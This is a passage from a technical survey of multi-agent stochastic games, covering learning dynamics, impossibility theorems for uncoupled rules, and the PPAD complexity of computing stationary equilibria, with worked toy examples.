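| Exact equilibrium | 0.667 | 0.417 |

The smoothed values determine the strategies, unlike the exact equilibrium values. At a temperature of 0.1, sending is worth about 0.06 more to player 1 than keeping, so player 1 sends with probability 0.638.

The steps have to be small, though, whereas ordinary value iteration moves the state values all the way to their targets in each round. Near the resting point, the values can move at most about 8% of the way per round without overshooting when the temperature is 0.1, and about 0.1% when it is 0.01.

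### Fictitious play and best-response dynamics

In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, players can see each other's actions. Each treats the frequencies of the other's past actions as a fixed strategy and plays a best response to it. Ozdaglar and colleagues recall that fictitious play converges in one-shot games that are zero-sum or have a shared reward, and that in 1964 Shapley found a general-sum game in which it doesn't.

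Best-response dynamics are the continuous-time version. Leslie, Perkins and Xu (2020), in *Best-response Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, extend them to several states. In every state, each player's mix moves towards a best response at constant speed, while the state value moves more and more slowly:

change in π^i(·|x) = best response − π^i(·|x)

change in v(x) = (current expected payoff − v(x)) / t

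The current payoff includes the discounted state values. The proof tracks the two players' total possible gain from switching to best responses. In a zero-sum game with fixed payoffs, this total shrinks by 63% per unit of time. Since the payoffs change at a rate of order 1/t, the players can keep up with them, and the error in the state values falls in proportion to 1/t. Perkins had earlier recomputed the future payoffs from the current strategies at every moment, and could prove convergence only for impatient players.

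Different speeds aren't always necessary for convergence. *Fictitious Play and Best-Response Dynamics* (Baudin and Laraki, 2021) proves convergence for a family of rules, some of which update strategies and values at the same speed. The results also cover games with a shared reward.

| Method | What players know or see | Convergence proved for |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised Q-learning | State and own reward | Zero-sum games |
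| Leslie and colleagues | Rewards, transition probabilities, the other's current mix | Zero-sum games |
| Baudin and Laraki | Rewards, transition probabilities, the other's past actions | Zero-sum and shared-reward games |

*Smooth Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games with Perturbed Payoffs and Unknown Transitions* (2022) covers players who learn the transition probabilities as they play. It uses separate proofs for zero-sum and shared-reward games, and notes that no unified proof is known even for games with one state.

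### Following the slope of one's own reward

Policy-gradient methods change the strategy directly. Let d(x) be the expected discounted number of visits to state x, where a visit t stages from now counts as β^t. Suppose player i shifts a small probability s from one action to another in state x. At each visit to x, the player gains s times the difference between the two marginal values. Over all visits, the gain is s × d(x) times that difference, so, as in the earlier existence proof, the slope for an action is

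d(x) × Q^i(x,a^i)

If the gate is always open and player 1 starts in state 1 and always stays, d(1) is 4. Moving is worth 4.5 and staying is worth 4, so the slope for shifting probability to moving is 4 × 0.5 = 2. A player can estimate the slope from their own rewards alone. But because the slope is weighted by d(x), it is nearly zero in states that the players rarely visit, however bad their actions there are.

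A player's total reward isn't a concave function of their own strategy, so general theory doesn't guarantee that gradient methods converge, even in zero-sum games, as Baudin and Laraki point out. *Independent learning dynamics for stochastic games* (Ozdaglar, 2023) cites a 2020 result by Daskalakis and colleagues for zero-sum games, but it requires the players to coordinate their learning rates. Their learning isn't fully independent if they have to agree on who learns faster.

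More is known about potential games. Etesami (2026), in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, compares earlier results, including those of Ding, Sun, Maheshwari and their colleagues, with a new one. In the table, ε is the most that a player could still gain by deviating:

| Result | Players learn from | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Exact slopes | About 1/ε² rounds |
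| Sun and colleagues | Exact values, with a clear gap between good and bad actions | About 1/ε rounds |
| Barakat and colleagues | Samples from play | About 1/ε⁵ samples |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | Own rewards in one continuous run | Convergence, no rate |
| Etesami | Own costs in one continuous run | Average gain of about T^(−2/15) after T stages, plus fixed errors |

Etesami's setting is closest to real play, but convergence is very slow. Halving the part of the bound that shrinks takes about 180 times as many stages. The bound also includes errors that more play doesn't remove, one of which depends on how much a single player's action can change the transition probabilities.

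For general-sum games, the results are mostly negative. Etesami cites work by Mazumdar and colleagues on games with continuous states and quadratic costs, where policy gradient doesn't converge to an equilibrium even when it starts near one.

Independent learners can do better if they settle for coarse correlated equilibria. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) gives an algorithm for learning these equilibria without restrictions on the game. If each player learns their exact marginal values after every run of an H-stage game, the possible gain from deviating after T runs is about T^(−3/(3H+1)). Halving this gain takes about 40 times as many runs for five stages and about 1,300 times as many for ten.

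This guarantee requires all players to use the algorithm. A learner facing an arbitrary opponent in a game with unknown transition probabilities may need on the order of 2^H runs before its average regret becomes small, according to a lower bound cited in *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games* (2022).

### Why no such rule works in every game

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved the theorem that Prasad and colleagues cited. It concerns uncoupled rules, in which each player's change of strategy may depend on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. It says that no uncoupled rule can meet all these conditions in every game:

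- Time is continuous, and the rule involves no randomness and no memory of past play.
- The speed of change is a continuously differentiable function of the current strategies.
- In any game with exactly one equilibrium, the strategies converge to it from every starting point.
- Small deviations from the equilibrium die out exponentially. In technical terms, every eigenvalue of the rule's Jacobian matrix there has a negative real part.

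The rule fails even if it only has to work for games very close to one particular game. Hart and Mas-Colell don't assume that players try to improve their payoffs, so the only obstacle is a lack of information.

The gate game with the fee illustrates the proof. In equilibrium, player 1 moves with probability m ≈ 0.36, which depends only on player 2's rewards. Changing the fee can make any nearby value of m the equilibrium value, while player 2 still shuts the gate with probability 1/3. Player 1's learning rule must leave m unchanged at each of these equilibria. Because the rule can't depend on the fee, it must leave m unchanged at all of these points, whatever the fee is. So player 1 doesn't correct a small change in m. By the same argument, player 2 doesn't correct a small change in the probability of shutting the gate. Both diagonal entries of the Jacobian are therefore zero, so its eigenvalues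 add up to zero and can't both have negative real parts.

Hart and Mas-Colell use a game with three players, each of whom wants to choose a different action from the next player. They note that the theorem doesn't apply to zero-sum and potential games, because players in those games can infer something about the other's payoffs from their own. In a zero-sum game, we couldn't change the fee without also changing player 1's rewards.

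The result for the keep-or-send game doesn't contradict the theorem, because the stored action and state values are a form of memory and smoothing leads only to an approximate equilibrium. Smoothing also doesn't always work. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) shows that if a mixed equilibrium lacks a property called uniform stability, some smoothed best-response rules become unstable near it at low temperatures.

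### Randomness and memory

Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, found that players can get around the theorem by searching at random, if they remember enough past rounds. Their results are for repeated one-shot games. If players remember only the last round, no uncoupled rule finds a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. Prasad and colleagues later tested ON-SGSP on one of the counterexamples, a three-action game.

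Players can reach a pure equilibrium by remembering only the last two rounds. If no one changed actions between those rounds and a player's own action was a best response, that player repeats it. Otherwise, the player chooses at random. The players eventually play a pure equilibrium twice in a row by chance and then stay there. With ten actions each and one pure equilibrium, this takes roughly 10,000 rounds, so it is closer to exhaustive search than to learning.

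For mixed equilibria, a longer but finite memory of recent rounds brings the long-run frequencies of play close to an equilibrium. To make the strategies themselves converge, players also need to store information that doesn't expire after a fixed number of rounds. All these rules require players to see each other's actions. Hart and Mas-Colell expect that players who see only their own payoffs would have to keep experimenting even at an equilibrium, so at best they would be close to it most of the time.

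### When players may know everything

A learning rule can fail even if it isn't uncoupled. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) let the rule use every player's payoffs, but still exclude randomness and memory. They describe a game with three actions per player whose equilibria form a closed loop, and prove that no continuous rule can have exactly these equilibria as its long-run outcomes. The same is true of approximate equilibria in nearby games, even when a player is allowed to gain up to about 0.09, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1, by changing strategy alone.

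Roughly, the reason is that the space of all strategies has no hole, so a continuous motion can't shrink it onto a loop without moving the loop's points. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) finds the same obstacle in a zero-sum game in which each player chooses three numbers between 0 and 1 and the payoffs are quadratic. The loop in that game consists of points where neither player can gain, to first order, by making a small change alone. The equilibria of a finite zero-sum stochastic game can't form such a loop, because the optimal mixes in each state form a convex set.

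Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that the 2022 theorem relies on a game with an unusual coincidence in its payoffs and on a strict definition of convergence. In almost all two-player one-shot games, players can converge by following a simple rule in which they pick an equilibrium and move straight towards it, but they must already know where the equilibrium is to take even one step. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that a rule with quickly computable steps can reach equilibrium in every game only if an efficient algorithm for computing Nash equilibria exists.

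## How hard it is to compute an equilibrium

At least one method finds a stationary equilibrium in almost every finite discounted game, but no known method is always fast. Complexity theory gives strong reasons to doubt that such a method exists. The difficulty remains even when only one player acts in each state, which makes each individual decision easy.

### Following a path from two one-player problems

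Herings and Peeters (2000), in *Stationary Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, start from a version of the game in which each player has a fixed belief about the other's strategy, called a prior, and so faces a separate, ordinary MDP. The method then gradually replaces the prior with the other player's current strategy. At stage t, each player responds to a mix with weight 1 − t on the prior and t on the current strategy, so a solution at t = 1 is a stationary equilibrium. Harsanyi and Selten had designed a similar "tracing procedure" for games without states.

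We can trace the path by hand in the gate game with the fee. Suppose each player's prior makes the other's two actions equally likely. Player 1 stays, because moving is better only if the gate is shut less than a third of the time. Player 2 shuts the gate, which is worth the fee if player 1 moves with probability above 0.359.

| t | Player 1 moves with probability | Player 2 shuts the gate with probability |
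|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.283 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.283 | 0 | Falls from 1 to 0 |
| 0.283 to 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.333 | Rises from 0 to 0.076 | 0 |
| 0.333 to 1 | Rises from 0.076 to 0.359 | Rises from 0 to 0.333 |

As t rises, player 2 gives more weight to the fact that player 1 never moves. At t = 0.283, player 2 thinks player 1 moves with probability 0.359, and is indifferent between shutting the gate and leaving it open. Along the next part of the path, t stays fixed while player 2 changes from shutting the gate to leaving it open. Player 1 reaches a similar point at t = 1/3. From there on, both players randomise, and the path ends at the equilibrium we found earlier.

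The path has a corner wherever a player starts or stops using an action. Herings and Peeters change the variables to smooth these corners, so standard software can follow the path. They prove that in almost all games a single path leads from any prior to an equilibrium, and they call their algorithm the first with such a guarantee for any number of players.

Each step along the path has to adjust all the strategies and values together. In the two-robot game, this would mean 9,632 unknowns at every step. The convergence theorem also gives no upper bound on the path's length.

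### Rival firms with several equilibria

Economists use stochastic games to model firms that invest and compete over many years. Herings and Peeters present numerical methods as a way to make progress with such models. These models can have several equilibria for the same parameters, as a small invented example shows.

Each of two firms can pay 3 to develop a new product. If only one firm invests, it earns 3 a year forever, starting next year, and the other earns nothing. If both invest in the same year, a price war wipes out their profits. If neither does, they face the same choice next year. With β = 3/4, a firm that invests alone gets −3 + ¾ × 12 = 6, and if both invest, each loses 3. If the rival invests with probability p, investing is therefore worth 6 − 9p, which is positive when p is below 2/3. The coupled equations have three solutions:

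| Equilibrium | Firm 1's value | Firm 2's value |
|---|---|---|
| Only firm 1 invests | 6 | 0 |
| Only firm 2 invests | 0 | 6 |
| Each invests with probability 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

Simple iteration does not find at least one of these equilibria. If neither firm plans to invest and they take turns switching to a best response, whichever goes first invests and the other waits. If they switch simultaneously, both invest, then both wait, alternating forever. Neither procedure leads to the mixed equilibrium, because if one firm's probability differs even slightly from 2/3, the other's best response is to invest for certain or not at all.

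With path following, the prior determines which equilibrium we find. Suppose firm 1 expects firm 2 to invest with probability 0.5, and firm 2 expects firm 1 to invest with probability 0.55. Both invest at first. As t rises, each firm gives more weight to the other's actual choice. Firm 2's belief that firm 1 will invest reaches 2/3 first, at t = 0.26. Firm 2 then stops investing, and the path ends with only firm 1 investing. If we swap the priors, only firm 2 invests. If the priors are equal, both firms become indifferent at once and the path splits. Such ties are why the theorem includes the words "almost all", though later versions of the method also handle them.

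No pair of unequal priors leads to the mixed equilibrium in this game. With priors of 0.5 and 0.55, the mixed equilibrium lies on a separate path. That path starts at t = 1 from the equilibrium where only firm 2 invests, goes back to t = 1/3, then turns around and reaches the mixed equilibrium at t = 1.

Herings and Peeters also show that almost every game has an odd number of stationary equilibria. This is because only one path starts at t = 0, and it ends at one equilibrium, while paths with both ends at t = 1 join any others in pairs. They call the number of equilibria "overwhelming" in general, so even a researcher who finds several from different priors can't assume that the list is complete.

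### Problems that always have a solution

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Because a stationary equilibrium always exists, the relevant class for the problem of computing one is PPAD, which Papadimitriou defined in 1994. PPAD contains problems in which a solution must exist because a path that starts somewhere must end somewhere. Computer scientists often show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-hard, but this mostly concerns problems that may have no solution.

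The model problem for PPAD involves a huge set of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. A short program calculates the neighbours of any point. Given one point where a path starts, we have to find another point where a path starts or ends. Following the arrows always works, but if each point has a name of 100 binary digits, there can be about 10^30 points on the way, and nobody knows a general shortcut.

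A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give one for every problem in PPAD. It is PPAD-complete if it also belongs to PPAD.

Finding an equilibrium of a general stochastic game is PPAD-hard because one-shot games are a special case, and finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game is PPAD-complete even with two players. Jin and colleagues prove that finding an approximate stationary equilibrium is also in PPAD, as long as the discount factor isn't too close to 1 and the required accuracy isn't too fine. So having many states and an infinite horizon doesn't put the problem in a harder class. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* claimed this result earlier, but Jin and colleagues write that they could not verify one step of its proof.

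### Why taking turns doesn't make it easy

Computing an equilibrium is PPAD-hard even when only one player acts in each state, though the proof can't rely on the one-shot game there, which is trivial. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2023) prove this in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* for two players who take turns and a discount factor of 1/2. The problem remains hard even if we only require that neither player can gain more than some small constant by deviating, from any starting state. The difficulty therefore doesn't depend on very patient players or on accuracy that becomes finer as the game grows.

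The result also applies to coarse correlated equilibria, which linear programming finds efficiently in one-shot games. When only one player acts in each state, there are no simultaneous choices to correlate, so stationary coarse correlated equilibria and stationary Nash equilibria are equivalent.

The proof turns a logical circuit into a game. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, from October 2025, gives a simpler version. Each point in the circuit becomes a state in which one player chooses action 0 or 1. A probability near 0 or 1 represents that logical value, and anything in between is undecided. The rewards make each player's best response carry out a logical operation.

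For example, a NOT gate should output the opposite of its input. The input is a state u, where player 2 gives player 1 a reward of 1 by choosing action 1 and nothing by choosing action 0. The output is a state v, where player 1 chooses between going to u (action 0) and taking an exit (action 1). The exit gives player 1 a reward of 0.65 at the next stage and nothing afterwards. Player 1 may also receive rewards after u, but the construction limits their discounted value to 1/6.

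| Probability of action 1 in u | Value of going to u | Value of the exit | Player 1's choice in v |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.05 | At most 0.19 | 0.325 | Action 1 |
| At least 0.93 | At least 0.465 | 0.325 | Action 0 |

Player 2 earns nothing in u under either action, so its choice depends only on where the actions lead. Other gates control this choice in the same way. In an OR gate, for example, player 1 chooses between an exit and a random move to one of two input states.

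A third type of gate, PURIFY, deals with undecided values. It has two output states, each offering a choice between going to the input state u and taking an exit. One exit yields 0.43 and the other 0.87. If the probability of action 1 in u is at least 0.49, going to u is better than the lower exit, and if it is at most 0.49, the higher exit is better than going to u. So at least one output is always clearly 0 or 1.

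These circuits may contain loops, so we can't always evaluate them gate by gate. The keep-or-send game has a small loop. Player 1 wants to send if player 2 keeps, which is a NOT gate, while player 2 wants to send if player 1 sends, which is a copy. No assignment of 0 and 1 satisfies both, so the players have to randomise. Deligkas and colleagues proved in 2022 that finding a valid assignment in a large circuit with many such loops is PPAD-complete, although one always exists.

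Jin and colleagues used a separate player for each state. With only two players, the rewards that make one gate work can change a player's incentives at another gate. Daskalakis and colleagues solve this by rearranging the circuit in a complicated way. The 2025 proof starts from circuits whose points already fall into two groups, with connections only between the groups, so each player can control one group.

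Finding strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy, whatever the starting state, is PPAD-hard for any ε below about 0.0006 of the payoff range. The proof does not show whether finding an equilibrium to within 1% is hard. If the possible gain only has to be small on average over the starting states, Daskalakis and colleagues prove hardness only for an accuracy that gets finer as the number of states grows, unless they assume an unproved conjecture.

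### Exact equilibria with two players, and with more

*On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* proves that finding an exact equilibrium is also in PPAD when two players take turns. Together with the hardness result, this makes the problem PPAD-complete.

The coupled equations are hard to solve mainly because they multiply unknown probabilities by unknown values. The proof avoids these products by looking for the values first. In the keep-or-send game, player 1 is indifferent in state 1, where player 2 gets 4 if player 1 keeps and 6 if player 1 sends. We can therefore let v^2(1) be any number from 4 to 6 instead of guessing the probability that player 1 sends. The other equations then give v^2(1) = 16/3, so player 1 must send with probability 2/3.

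In general, once we know both players' equilibrium state values, linear programming finds the strategies. Zinkevich and colleagues found that the joint-action values lack this information. Finding the state values is PPAD-hard. The problem is also in PPAD, because the equations for the state values require only addition, multiplication by known constants, and taking the larger or smaller of two numbers, and a known theorem puts fixed-point problems of this kind in PPAD.

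It follows that if the rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor are all rational, the game has a rational equilibrium. This isn't true of the gate game with the fee, where the players move simultaneously. The proof also shows that Lemke's algorithm, a classic method that follows a path from corner to corner of a region, could in principle find an equilibrium. How well it would work in practice is an open question.

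The argument fails with three players because player 1's mix in a state would have to produce the right values for players 2 and 3 at the same time. Each value may be possible separately but require a different mix. The exact complexity for three or more players is still open.

Finding an exact equilibrium for four players is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots is larger than a given whole number. In the proof, the fourth player chooses between a fixed reward and random entry into one of several three-player games, whose equilibrium values contain the square roots. The fourth player's best choice shows whether the sum is larger. The sum and the whole number can agree to a great many digits, and no known method compares them efficiently in every case.

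### What hardness means for a given game

Hardness here means that no algorithm is efficient on every game in an infinite family, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved efficiently. Individual games in the family may still be easy. We can solve the keep-or-send game by hand, and value iteration converged in most of the random games that Zinkevich and colleagues tried. Jin and colleagues show that approximate equilibria of turn-based games can be computed in polynomial time if the number of states is fixed.

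The result also limits learning rules, because a computer can simulate them. If a rule with quickly computable steps reached an approximate stationary equilibrium in a polynomial number of rounds in every game, simulating it would solve every problem in PPAD efficiently. ON-SGSP would probably have needed extremely long runs in some games even if its convergence theorem had been correct.

For a particular model, it's reasonable to try path following or even value iteration, and then check the Bellman errors of the result. This check is quick, even if finding the equilibrium is slow.

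### Strategies that vary with time

The problem becomes much easier if the players may use different strategies at different stages. We can choose a last stage, solve the one-shot game there, use the resulting values to solve the stage before, and so on back to the start. This is value iteration again, except that we keep the strategies from every round, so they don't need to converge.

In the keep-or-send game, each player's total is between 0 and 12. After 25 stages, the discounted value of all later payoffs is at most 12 × 0.75^25 ≈ 0.009. So if the players use the strategies from the first 25 rounds of value iteration in reverse order, neither can gain more than 0.009 by deviating, whatever they do afterwards. In any turn-based game, each stage only requires taking a maximum in each state. With simultaneous moves, linear programming can find a coarse correlated equilibrium at each stage,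 but finding a Nash equilibrium of the stage is still hard.

The drawback is that players need to keep track of the date, as they do with cyclic equilibria. The number of stages also grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − β).

If the players don't know the rewards or transition probabilities, they also have to explore. Daskalakis and colleagues give an algorithm that learns a time-varying coarse correlated equilibrium from a number of runs proportional, apart from logarithms, to

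H^10 × S³ × A / ε³

where H is the number of stages, S the number of states and A the largest number of actions any player has. Earlier algorithms for learning equilibria of this type could need a number of runs that grew exponentially with the number of players. Ten players with five actions each have about 9.8 million joint actions, but A is only 5. Still, doubling the number of stages multiplies the bound by 1,024, so it is mainly of theoretical interest.

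Convergence is faster when each player can calculate their expected rewards and transition probabilities exactly. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (Yorulmaz and Basar, 2025) reduces a player's possible gain from deviating after T rounds to the order of log T / T. The best earlier bound for coarse correlated equilibria was of order (log T)^5 / T. At a million rounds, the extra factor of (log T)^4 is about 36,000, although the constants in the two bounds also differ.

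### Games with a single controller or local rewards

In the games that Kalogiannis and Panageas study, where the players' rewards sum to zero, coarse correlated equilibria yield Nash equilibria, as they do in two-player zero-sum games. This property alone doesn't make stationary equilibria easy to find.

Any two-player turn-based game can be made zero-sum by adding a third player who makes no decisions and receives minus the sum of the other two players' rewards. The first two players still face the same problem as before, which is PPAD-hard. The efficient method for Kalogiannis and Panageas's games therefore can't be extended to stationary strategies unless every problem in PPAD can be solved efficiently.

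Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2023), in *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions*, find that the exception is a star-shaped network, where one central player interacts with all the others, who don't interact with each other. For more than two players, the paper's definition of these games then allows only the central player to influence the transitions. The other players' actions don't affect what comes next, so they can treat each state as a one-shot game. Park and colleagues prove that a version of fictitious play converges to a stationary Nash equilibrium in these games.

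Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Policy Gradient in Multi-Player Markov Games with a Single Controller*, prove a more general result for games in which one player controls all the transitions and coarse correlated equilibria yield Nash equilibria. In these games, a gradient method that gives extra weight to the latest gradients finds a stationary equilibrium to within error ε in about 1/ε² rounds, so halving the error takes about four times as many rounds. Anagnostides and colleagues doubt that the single-controller condition can be relaxed much, because equilibria are already hard to compute in turn-based games with two controllers.

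Jin and colleagues identify a different easy class, in which the players take turns and each controls one state. Each player receives rewards only in their own state, and these rewards are either all positive or all negative. Such a game always has a pure equilibrium, and an approximate equilibrium can be found in polynomial time by letting players switch to better actions one at a time. A player with positive rewards, for example, wants high rewards and frequent returns to their own state. In the keep-or-send game, each player also controls one state, but each earns rewards in the other's state too, and their best responses cycle.
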